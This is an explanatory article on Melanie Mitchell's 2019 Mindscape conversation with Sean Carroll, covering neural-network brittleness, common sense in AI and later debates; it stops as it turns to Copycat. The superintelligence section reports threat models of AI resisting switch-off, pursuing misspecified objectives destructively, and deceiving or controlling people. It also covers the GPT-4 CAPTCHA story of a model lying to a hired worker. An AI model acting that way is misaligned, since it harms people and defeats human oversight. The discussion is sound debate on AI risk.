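# Melanie Mitchell on Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast: AI, common sense and understanding

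## The 2019 episode and its case that machines lacked common sense

Mindscape is an interview podcast on science, philosophy and culture that the physicist Sean Carroll (then at Caltech, now at Johns Hopkins University) has hosted since July 2018. On 14 October 2019 he released episode 68, a conversation of about eighty minutes with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Mitchell had just published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, a book for general readers on what AI could and could not do. The transcript, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, returns repeatedly to the point that machines had beaten the best human players at chess and Go but lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and people that humans use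 without noticing.

Mitchell appears to have been a guest only once, although Carroll discussed her work again in a solo episode in November 2023. Mindscape's *Podcast Archives* and front page list no return visit between November 2025 and November 2026.

### The visit to Google

Mitchell's book grew out of a meeting at Google in Mountain View around 2014. Some of the company's AI staff had invited her doctoral adviser, Douglas Hofstadter, to talk about how to advance the field, and Mitchell went along. Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular 1979 book about minds and machines, told the engineers that AI terrified him and that he loathed it. He worried less about a machine takeover than about human genius turning out to be easy to copy. He feared that a program running on what he called cheap tricks would write music as profound as Chopin's.

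He had a precedent in mind. The composer David Cope had written a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, that picked out statistical patterns in a composer's works and produced new pieces in the same style. Hofstadter tried one of its Chopin imitations on an audience at the Eastman School of Music, and by Mitchell's account the theorists and composers there could not tell which piece was the real Chopin. The Google engineers, for their part, felt sure that human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell came away baffled by both sides. She shared neither the terror nor the confidence, and she wrote the book to find out what state AI was really in. (Later in the conversation she admitted that intelligence might be cheap tricks all the way down. She hoped not, and didn't think so.)

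### From the perceptron to deep learning

Carroll asked her to begin with the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s as a crude model of a brain cell. A perceptron takes in numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. It multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $w$, adds up the products, and fires if the sum passes a threshold $\theta$:

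$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta$$

A perceptron can learn to recognize an 8 from examples, without anyone writing down what an 8 looks like. Its weights start out random. It outputs yes or no for each example, and if the output is wrong, a learning rule adjusts the weights slightly to move the weighted sum in the right direction.

Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are some things no perceptron can learn, however many examples it gets. In the standard textbook example, which did not come up in the episode, a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must fire only when exactly one of them is 1. To stay silent when both are 0, it must have a threshold $\theta \geq 0$. To fire when either input alone is 1, it must have weights $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$, so it wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

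A hidden layer, a row of units between input and output, removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can fire when at least one input is on, another only when both are, and the output unit can subtract the second from the first. In Mitchell's example, a hidden unit in a digit reader might come to represent a loop, which no single pixel can show. Networks with hidden layers were hard to train because it was unclear how much each earlier weight contributed to an error in the output. Back-propagation, which Mitchell dated to the later 1970s, solves this with calculus. Working backwards from the error, it computes how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

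Deep learning applies this procedure to neural networks with several hidden layers, usually with a lot of data. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn the same way. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and back-propagation adjusts the weights according to how far off the prediction was. After the model has been trained on vast amounts of text, its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

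The most important networks in the 2019 conversation were convolutional networks, which process images. Each unit in the lowest layer looks at one small patch of the picture, and after training these units respond to edges, much like the cells that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual system. A listener correctly objected in the comments that Mitchell had left out the essential feature. Every neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, but a convolutional network also uses the same weights at every position, so one edge detector in effect sweeps across the whole image. Training averages the changes calculated for the different positions before updating the shared weights. This design helps the network recognize an object when its position in the image changes, but gives no comparable help when the object is rotated.

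### Fire trucks and elephant skin

A trained network may contain millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what it has learned. In Mitchell's example, a face recognition network that scores well may be responding to a texture that happens to appear with certain people in the training pictures, and that link can fail to hold when the setting changes.

As evidence, she described researchers who trained a network on fire trucks and then photoshopped the trucks upside down, sideways or into the sky. The best match for her description is *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), though Alcorn, Li and colleagues used computer-generated 3D objects and an existing Google network, Inception-v3, that already recognised a thousand categories. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the thirty most realistic, including a fire truck, a school bus and a traffic light. The network named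 these objects correctly 83% of the time in ordinary views, slightly better than it did on real photographs. They then placed each object at random angles and positions. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of poses. It labelled the fire truck a fireboat in one pose, with 98% confidence. Tilting an object by as little as eight degrees or shifting it sideways by two pixels could change the answer.

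The 3% figure sounds worse than it is. Correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera, so some of the failures involve small, distant objects, and the experiment did not measure how people would score on the same random poses. Still, many of the misread pictures are easy for a person. The attempt to fix the problem is stronger evidence of the network's limits. When Alcorn and colleagues added odd poses to the training of another network, its error rate on those same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. It still failed 89.2% of the time on new objects from the same categories, which suggests it had learned to recognize thirty particular objects in odd poses but hardly anything about recognizing rotated objects in general.

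Carroll brought up texture. He had read that an image network shown a cat with the skin of an elephant will call it an elephant. This finding comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and showed them to four standard networks and to people, who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and the networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time.

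Here, though, retraining worked. The researchers repainted the network's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. When one of the four networks was retrained from scratch on these pictures, its share of answers based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, and it also handled most kinds of image distortion better. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the data, and the same architecture could learn to use shape, so the elephant-skinned cat doesn't prove a built-in limit.

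### Games, roads and intuitive physics

Carroll was less impressed than most people by computers that win at chess and Go. He said those games have fixed rules and reward calculation, so they are the most obvious places for a computer to win. He was more impressed that humans, who calculate so badly, can play them well at all. Soccer or baseball, he thought, would be different. Mitchell was willing to be impressed, and she reminded him that in the 1960s and 1970s some very smart people had expected that a computer playing chess at grandmaster level would mean AI was solved. But she agreed that skill at Go might not carry over to anything in the real world, and she used Minsky's phrase "easy things are hard" to describe the general pattern.

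Mitchell's main example was self-driving cars. Most driving is uneventful, and the difficulty lies in the enormous variety of rare events that a car has to handle correctly, such as a tumbleweed in the road or a fire engine starting its siren. A person knows that a snowman on the verge will not cross the street, and relaxes on seeing that a dog is on a leash. The cars of 2019 lacked that knowledge, and Mitchell had heard that they braked a lot for things no human would consider obstacles. Driverless cars have since progressed further than her account might suggest. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It operates only within chosen service areas and keeps remote staff on hand for confusing situations, which partly works around the problem of rare events rather than solving it.

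Mitchell said the cars lacked, first, intuitive physics, the grasp of how ordinary objects behave that babies either have at birth or pick up very early. It includes knowing that a dropped ball falls and that a thing that passes behind a screen still exists. It rests on the more basic ideas that the world divides into objects and that some events cause others. Carroll mentioned Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for his work on causality, who had long criticized AI researchers for leaving cause and effect out of their programs. Mitchell doubted that a network could learn even the concept of a cause from a large amount of data.

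### The Breakout experiment

She illustrated this with the Atari game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The AI company DeepMind had trained a program to play it at a superhuman level using only the pixels on the screen. She said that when another group moved the paddle up two pixels, the program could not play at all, because it had never learned the concept of a paddle.

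The experiment is real, but retellings had embellished it. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the company Vicarious AI, reports tests of a player that the researchers had trained themselves using A3C, a DeepMind learning method. After training on normal Breakout, the player faced a version with the paddle "a few pixels" higher and had no chance to practise. It averaged 0.60 points a game from the picture alone. When the researchers also marked which pixels belonged to the ball, the walls, the bricks and the parts of the paddle, it averaged 11.10. Their own system, the Schema Network, which starts from a list of objects and learns rules about what causes what, averaged 41.42.

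The paper gives no score for the A3C player on the normal game, so how far its score fell is unknown. The player had also trained on only 200,000 frames, while Atari programs usually train on 200 million. The winning system belonged to the people who ran the comparison. On this evidence alone, the claim that the player "could not play at all because it had no concept of a paddle" is a reasonable guess.

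Much better evidence came six years later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested programs fully trained on 17 Atari games on altered versions of those games, most of them made easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was heading toward the program. Earlier work had found that Pong programs follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, since the two normally move up and down together. About 130 people of ordinary ability also each learned one of 15 games and then played its altered version.

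People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games, while the programs' scores mostly collapsed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard networks, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average over the altered games remained superhuman. Because the changes made the tasks easier for people, greater difficulty cannot explain the drop. Mitchell's point about Breakout therefore holds for programs of that type, and the evidence for it extends well beyond the single example of a shifted paddle.

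### Cyc, innate ideas and learning from data

One way to give a machine common sense is to write it down. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had pursued for more than thirty years, stores everyday facts as statements in a logical language and deduces further facts from them. These include the facts that every human has a mother and that nobody can be in two places at once. Carroll had come across a claim by Lenat that the project might be 5% of the way there, and asked whether Mitchell believed it. She didn't, because she had no idea how he had got the number and thought that nobody could list all the propositions a person knows (without such a list, it is hard to say what the 5% would be a percentage of).

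In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the US military research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) called Cyc impressive but judged that it had never become a generally useful source of common sense. Its symbols are all-or-nothing, unlike human concepts, and a question in plain English never quite matches the terms in its database.

Mitchell leaned towards building in only a few basic concepts, such as object and cause. Evolution may have equipped babies with such concepts to get the rest of learning started, and AI programs may need something similar. Carroll called this teaching computers metaphysics rather than physics, and she liked the word. Many deep-learning researchers regarded building in concepts as cheating. They had some historical support, since hand-built knowledge had made earlier AI systems brittle, and nobody can foresee every case a rule will have to cover. Carroll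 added another argument for their side, which was that the Go program AlphaGo did better once its makers let it train itself instead of studying human play. The field's leaders also disagreed with each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had just shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for deep learning, and at a conference that year Mitchell heard that Hinton was very optimistic while LeCun wanted something different.

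Carroll leaned towards building concepts into programs. He had suggested on the AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast that a program for reading the digit 3 might do better if it understood the concept of three. Fridman thought this was a very bad idea, but Mitchell did not. She pointed to Joshua Tenenbaum's group at MIT, whose programs recognise a written character partly by working out the pen strokes that made it.

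The experiments above do not settle the dispute for either side. The Schema Network did well at Breakout when it was given the objects in advance. But Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels. These programs coped with changes of colour and generally adapted better, but most changes to the rules of play still made them perform much worse. Being given the objects helps, but it is far from enough. A network trained on the repainted photographs, meanwhile, acquired a more human way of seeing from better data alone.

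### DARPA's simulated baby

Mitchell told Carroll about Machine Common Sense, a DARPA-funded programme to simulate a baby from birth to eighteen months. The system would learn from videos and virtual reality, then take the tests that psychologists give to infants. "We'll see," she said. She did not mention the programme's second branch. Gunning proposed one system that would learn from experience, like a child, and another that would learn by reading the Web, like a research librarian.

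The infant tests rely on surprise, since babies look longer at events that break the rules of the physical world. Similarly, an AI system can watch a short video and report whether the scene was plausible. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the programme's tests, in which an object crosses a room, passing behind two screens. In the impossible version, it never appears in the gap between them. To find out which feature caused a failure, the evaluators varied the object's path, whether there were screens, and whether the system had seen that object in training. The teams building the systems could generate practice scenes, but only plausible ones, and these left out some of the shapes or movements used in the test.

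Halfway through, the systems did better on plausible scenes when nothing hid the object, and better overall when it slid in a straight line than when someone tossed it. Some handled unfamiliar objects better than others. All of them tended to call a plausible scene impossible more often than they accepted an impossible one. Babies can do most of this by their first birthday. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), a related study partly funded by DARPA, covered people's goals and actions instead of objects, and the neural networks it tested also failed to capture what infants know. DARPA (2022) did report that robots performed better after training only in simulation.

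The programme was due to end in 2024. David Moore, who worked on the evaluation, later gave a talk he billed as a post-mortem, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, with the weaknesses of current AI among its topics. Neither its abstract nor DARPA's own summary, *Machine Common Sense*, reports final scores or suggests that anyone built a machine with a baby's common sense. The notes to *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, a Human Centered interview from Moore's 2023–24 fellowship at Stanford, describe language models as increasingly "intelligent" but still lacking an infant's ability to handle new situations without words or more training.

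By then, the librarian's approach of learning from text had overtaken the baby's. Large language models learn from text on a scale not foreseen in the 2018 plan, with hardly any of the built-in concepts that Mitchell had thought might be necessary. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could lead this far.

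The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded Mitchell of the Breakout story and of her remark to him about five years earlier that such machines could not transfer their brilliance to any other domain. He asked whether this was still true, since AI had just solved an old geometry problem of Paul Erdős by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Mitchell answered that the Breakout player had learned a single game, whereas language models train on everything, so in some sense "they don't have to transfer anything". She granted that bringing two unexpected things together was creative. But testing for transfer requires knowing that a task differs from what the system has already seen. That was easy with Breakout because the experimenters had moved the paddle themselves. Outsiders do not know what went into a language model, and Mitchell said she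 no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics.

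## Superintelligence, nearer harms and the forecasts made on the show

Late in the 2019 conversation, Carroll asked Mitchell whether she worried about superintelligent AI taking over the world. "That's the least of my worries right now," she said. Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual abilities, and she thought it was very far away. She also wasn't sure the idea made sense, because the intelligence of any animal, including humans, suits its ecological niche. It does well at whatever helped its ancestors survive and badly at much else. A machine with a different niche might be able to make sense of the foundations of quantum mechanics, for which humans may have the wrong kind of brain, but she didn't know whether that would make it superintelligent.

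Mitchell did not rule out superintelligence. She thinks of people as fancy machines, and she wasn't sure that other machines had any intrinsic limits.

Mitchell worried instead about deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), surveillance, and companies using AI before it was ready. Banks were using it to decide on loans, and bias made such uses worse. Face recognition programs trained mostly on pictures of white men made more mistakes on African Americans, and one system that answered questions about photographs tended to identify anyone cooking in a kitchen as a woman. Mitchell wanted tests for AI systems like the implicit bias tests that psychologists give to people. Attempts to remove the bias had limited success because too much correction made the systems less accurate.

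Carroll had raised the danger of superintelligence near the start, and he took it more seriously than Mitchell did. AI researchers pushed back when famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates warned about it, but Carroll did not find the pushback "especially convincing". He said people absorbed in day-to-day difficulties can miss something big. Mitchell agreed that it was worth stepping back to ask about the danger, but she found it strange how confidently people who had never worked in AI predicted its future.

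She mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who by her account expected AI to reach human level within ten years and to be a billion times more intelligent within another decade or two. Kurzweil's argument is that progress is exponential, and that an exponential curve doesn't look like one to somebody sitting in the middle of it. Carroll pointed out that some curves that don't look exponential really aren't. Most curves in nature that start out that way flatten or fall later, he said. The standard example, which did not come up on the show, is the logistic curve:

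$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the time when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Well before $t_0$, the curve is almost the same as the pure exponential $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$. Even at 5% of the ceiling, the two differ by only about 5%, so it is hard to tell them apart from early data. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's extrapolation, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is below human ability.

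### The four fallacies

Two years later, Mitchell turned several remarks from the show into a list of named errors. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, began with failed forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. She put such overconfidence down partly to four fallacies. (The number isn't sacred: according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, her talk of the same title had five.)

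The first fallacy is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step towards general intelligence. On the show, Mitchell used an analogy from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Someone who climbs the tallest tree can claim to be closer to the moon, but the best way to get there is to climb down and find a rocket. In the paper, the climber is a monkey, and Mitchell credits the analogy to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer.

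The second is "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard", which reverses the Minsky phrase that Mitchell had quoted to Carroll. People are unaware of how much work their brains do when they look around a room or walk down a crowded pavement, so they underestimate how hard these abilities are to automate. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

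For the third, Mitchell borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he made fun of programmers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. He wrote that they should call it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone. Mitchell applied this to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score AI systems. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. In the episode, she came closest to this point when she warned that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers and has nothing to do with profundity.

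The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell had told Carroll that AI researchers are secretly Cartesians, who treat the mind as separable from the body. She thought human-like intelligence needs a body, because people understand even abstract ideas through physical metaphors, but she would not say this of every possible kind of intelligence. In the paper she added that emotions and social biases may be part of human intelligence rather than obstacles to it.

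The first three fallacies remove some bad reasons for expecting superintelligence soon, but they don't show that it is distant. The second also counts against confident scepticism. If people can't tell by introspection which abilities are hard to automate, they also can't tell how long the remaining ones will take. For example, Mitchell's paper listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

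The fourth is potentially stronger, because if general intelligence requires a body and feelings, making disembodied networks larger will never be enough. But her evidence is about how humans think, and a machine might be generally intelligent without thinking that way. In March 2025 Mitchell discussed AI hype at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who did not share her view of embodiment. In their transcript, *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she called that view "an intuition" for which she had no proof, and said that even she had been surprised by how much models could learn from language alone. She still predicted that having a body would make learning far more efficient. This weaker claim is more plausible. ChatGPT, she noted, had reportedly trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has come across.

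### Russell's argument and Mitchell's reply

The best-known case for worrying about superintelligence doesn't depend on machines being human-like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, published his book *Human Compatible* in the same month as the episode. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot specify everything they care about, so the objective will omit something. A sufficiently capable machine may then find a plan that scores very well on the objective and destroys whatever the objective omits. In Russell's example, a climate control system must return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and its plan is to reduce the human population to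 zero.

Switching the machine off may not work either. Suppose it has some chance $p > 0$ of reaching its goal if it stays on, and no chance if somebody switches it off. Other things being equal, it is more likely to reach its goal if it prevents the switch-off. This is true even if it has no fear of death or built-in survival instinct.

Russell answered several objections that Mitchell also raised. One is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has helped them little. Mitchell's point about niches has the same weakness, because a machine could be worse than people at many things and still be better at the ones that determine who is in control.

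The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that it might well understand this, but said it wouldn't count them as problems because its objective doesn't mention them. His reply relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

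Russell responded to the argument that superintelligence is far off by asking what people would do if a large asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069. They would not wait until 2068 to prepare, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

Mitchell replied to Russell in The New York Times later that October with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She objected that he and Bostrom imagine a machine with all the flexibility of human intelligence and the speed and precision of a computer, but no common sense. She doubted that intelligence can be separated from common sense in this way, because in humans it is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self. She put generally intelligent machines "many decades, if not centuries" away. Such a machine's goals, she argued, would develop as it lived in human society rather than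 simply being inserted by somebody, and common sense and social judgment would restrain how it pursued them. She wrote "I can't prove it" about the view behind this argument, that general intelligence can't be isolated from apparently irrational human traits.

She supported it with a question from Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* about whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast. Hofstadter answered that it might not, since people's neurons do complex calculations all the time, yet people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. The same question had come up on Mindscape, where Carroll saw no practical problem in giving the computer a subroutine for arithmetic. Mitchell agreed, but said the computer wouldn't feel that the calculator was part of itself. Even if that's true, it hardly matters for safety. Today's language models routinely use calculators and run code,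 and they get the sums right whether or not they feel that the calculator is part of them.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a machine could be very good at planning without caring about what people want. Mitchell's essay nearly settles this by definition, because it treats values and social judgment as things "without which general intelligence cannot exist". Russell could accept this definition and still argue that a machine without them might be capable enough to do what he fears.

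She returned to the question on a podcast she co-hosted, Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*, recorded after the Nobel Prizes of 2024. She found it strange to suppose that a machine could be superintelligent in every way, including in its understanding of people, yet solve a problem for them in a way it knew they would reject. People who worry about this tell her that the machine won't care and will just maximize its reward. Mitchell said she didn't think intelligence works that way, or could, but she called the whole matter speculation and granted that it was possible. She mentioned the stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading had very unintended results. Those programs show that a machine can do damage without being anything like a person, but that is weak evidence that a superintelligent one would behave like that.

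### The Munk Debate

At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning one that could end human civilization or set it back permanently. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued for the motion with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four conducted just before the debate.

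Bengio said that recent progress had changed his mind. Current systems lacked some ingredients, but researchers might find these within a few years, and then somebody would misuse the resulting systems or give them careless instructions. He added that almost any goal makes self-preservation useful, so a machine might try to control or deceive people to achieve what it thought they had asked for. He did not know when this would happen, but he would worry even if it were twenty years away, because the world had done so little about climate change in several decades.

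Tegmark added another danger. He argued that companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions will outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer needed or in control. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning or anyone intending harm.

The two opponents gave different reassurances. LeCun expected machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but he thought making them safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and that if nobody could solve it, nobody would build them. Tegmark's point about competition challenges this last assumption. LeCun also said that chatbots like ChatGPT were intrinsically unsafe and would be dangerous if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe it would, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years. More than three years later, they are still the leading kind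 of AI.

Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems had no desires or agency. She thought the only plausible route to catastrophe was through bad actors, who would still have to get past the many layers of institutions and technology that make society resilient. She saw no evidence that AI would become autonomous enough in the near future to take over every human decision. She also complained about the evidence reaching the public, citing a New York Times report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him. By her account, a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in, and GPT-4 could not access the web. Her correction is fair, but Bengio's case did not depend on that story, and he said himself that GPT-4 was not dangerous.

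Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. The organisers' page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), reports a swing of three percentage points against it, which made Mitchell and LeCun the winners even though most of the audience still sided with their opponents. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but many more may have done so, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net swing. The result is also uncertain because the voting system reportedly failed on the night, an unknown number of people voted afterwards by email, and a figure of six points has also circulated.

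### Carroll's reasons for not dwelling on extinction

By November 2023, Carroll had moved closer to the researchers whose dismissals hadn't convinced him in 2019. Carroll (2023) ended his solo episode on language models by explaining why he didn't find it very useful to worry about AI wiping out humanity. He accepted that even a small chance of extinction would matter a great deal. But there is also a small chance that AI will save humanity from another threat, such as nuclear war or a pandemic weapon, and he thought these threats were much more likely. So the mere possibility of an AI catastrophe doesn't show that AI is bad on balance.

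This works against anyone who argues only that the danger is possible. Bengio and Tegmark thought it was much more likely than a bare possibility, so the two chances have to be estimated and compared, not assumed to cancel out.

Carroll objected mainly to the idea of a "God-like intelligence" that outwits its makers. He thought it wrongheaded to describe language models in terms of intelligence, values and goals, and spent most of his episode explaining why. Russell's argument mostly withstands this objection, since it requires only a system that selects actions for how well they serve an objective, whether or not people call that objective a goal. Carroll's objection has more force against the claim that a 2023 chatbot was such a system.

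His last reason was that AI was already making mistakes in helping to decide who got parole, a job or health insurance. If people learned to regulate those uses, he argued, they would get better at keeping AI safe in general, and this would take care of the existential risks too. Some of what they learned would probably carry over, such as the habit of testing systems before release, but a test for bias in hiring will not show whether a system would resist being switched off.

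### The forecasts and what happened

At the end of the 2019 episode, Carroll asked Mitchell to picture AI in fifty years. She imagined much better chatbots and terrifyingly good deepfakes, along with new legal frameworks, perhaps a complete surveillance state, and an arms race between the technology and people trying to fool it.

The chatbots and deepfakes took about five years to arrive. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Mitchell described cloned voices that can pass for someone the listener knows, programs that undress women in photographs, and AI-written falsehoods that appear as answers in Google searches. Someone had also used AI to produce a terrible book with the same title as hers. Amazon ignored her complaint until a Wired reporter interviewed her about it.

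Carroll chose the fifty-year horizon, and Mitchell never said that better chatbots would take that long. But she probably wouldn't have offered them as a picture of 2069 if she had expected ChatGPT in 2022. She was right that deepfakes would do serious harm, but she seems to have underestimated how fast AI would advance.

Her other claim was that no machine in 2019 had anything like the concepts it would need to do science in a meaningful way. That was reasonable, and later results can't refute it because it was only about the machines of the time. Carroll took a bigger risk in 2023, when he said he would not be surprised if language models failed to develop the insight for cutting-edge research on any reasonable timescale, although he added that he didn't know.

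Carroll's hunch was wrong, at least in mathematics. Less than three years later, an AI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Strogatz, who raised the problem with Mitchell in July 2026, said that if a person had spotted the connection behind the solution, mathematicians would have considered it an aesthetic high point.

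Mitchell was more guarded about the Erdős result. She told Quanta Magazine that it reminded her a little of an old program by Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had followed and how it had identified the right one.

Strogatz thought that pure mathematics might soon be over as a human pursuit. Mitchell asked whether that would mean machines were on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but led to little in other fields. She leaned towards the second. "Hard things are easier for machines", she said, and solving every Erdős problem would not mean that the average person had to fear for their job. She pointed to radiology, where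 Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take all the jobs within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

The comparison with Deep Blue is partly right. A computer can check a proof much as it can check for checkmate, and Mitchell is right that many questions in physics or biology can't be checked that way. But Deep Blue could only play chess. The models now doing mathematics also write code and hold conversations, and Mitchell had told Strogatz that they train on everything. Dreyfus's tree-climber is a poor description of a system that improves at many things at once.

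Mitchell sounded less certain than she had in 2019. Her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, fears that AI will soon do all the research in his field and improve itself. She said she would be worried too if she were starting out today.

Mitchell's latest dated remark on catastrophe appears to be from Princeton in March 2025. She said it was not surprising that many of the people building AI feared it could be an existential threat, since they already believed it was or would become extremely powerful. That may explain their fear, but it isn't an argument that they are wrong. When Strogatz mentioned "AI doomers and AI optimists" in July 2026, she agreed that this split existed, then talked about a different one.

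## Analogy and abstraction, from Copycat to tests of language models

Near the end of the 2019 conversation, Carroll asked why it is hard for a machine to form an abstract concept. Mitchell answered with the example of sameness. Telling whether two things are the same or different, she said, was something deep neural networks couldn't do "even in the simplest form", while people do it very easily. (Carroll pointed out that if you ask people what they mean by sameness, you soon get a philosophical argument.)

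The claim is too strong if taken literally. A perceptron can't test whether two inputs differ, but a network with a hidden layer can. The hard part is doing it "in general", as Mitchell also said. A network that has learned to match circles with circles and squares with squares must also match two shapes it has never seen, even if they look nothing like circles or squares.

Mitchell cared about sameness because she sees it as the root of analogy. In the 1980s, for example, people called the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran, "Irangate". Watergate began with a burglary, so the scandals looked very different, but people recognised both as government cover-ups.

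### Four answers to one puzzle

Carroll brought up a puzzle from Mitchell's book that shows the difficulty in miniature. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? They went through four answers on Mindscape, each of which follows from a rule that fits the example perfectly:

| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| pqrt | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet |
| pqrd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
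| pqrs | Replace every c by d (there is no c, so nothing changes) |
| abd | Replace any string by abd |

Most people say pqrt. Its rule identifies the changed letter by position and describes the change as a relation, so both parts apply to a new string. The other three rules mention particular letters that pqrs doesn't contain. But a rule can also be general in an unhelpful way. "Replace the third letter by its successor" gives pqss, which hardly anyone would choose. Mitchell said people are very good at being abstract in the right way, and admitted that "right" here means whatever people do.

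Carroll connected this to the philosophy of science, where any set of data fits infinitely many theories. He called this the Duhem-Quine thesis, though philosophers more often call it underdetermination. It is easy to prove for number sequences. The formula

$$a_n = n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

gives 1, 2, 3 for the first three terms whatever the value of $c$, and the fourth term is $4 + 6c$, which can be any number at all. One of Carroll's mathematics professors hated exam questions that ask for the next number, for this reason. Carroll's reply was that these are really science questions. They ask for patterns of the sort that the world contains, and some patterns are more sensible guesses than others. He thought this was exactly the common sense that computers lacked.

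### How Copycat chooses a rule

Mitchell had worked on such puzzles since her doctorate. On the Santa Fe Institute's podcast COMPLEXITY, she explained that Hofstadter was first interested in Bongard problems, in which the solver must find what one set of pictures shares and another lacks. He realised these would be really hard for a program, so he made a much simpler version out of letters. He and Mitchell built a program called Copycat, and her *Curriculum Vita* lists her 1990 dissertation as *Copycat: A Computer Model of High-Level Perception and Conceptual Slippage in Analogy-Making*.

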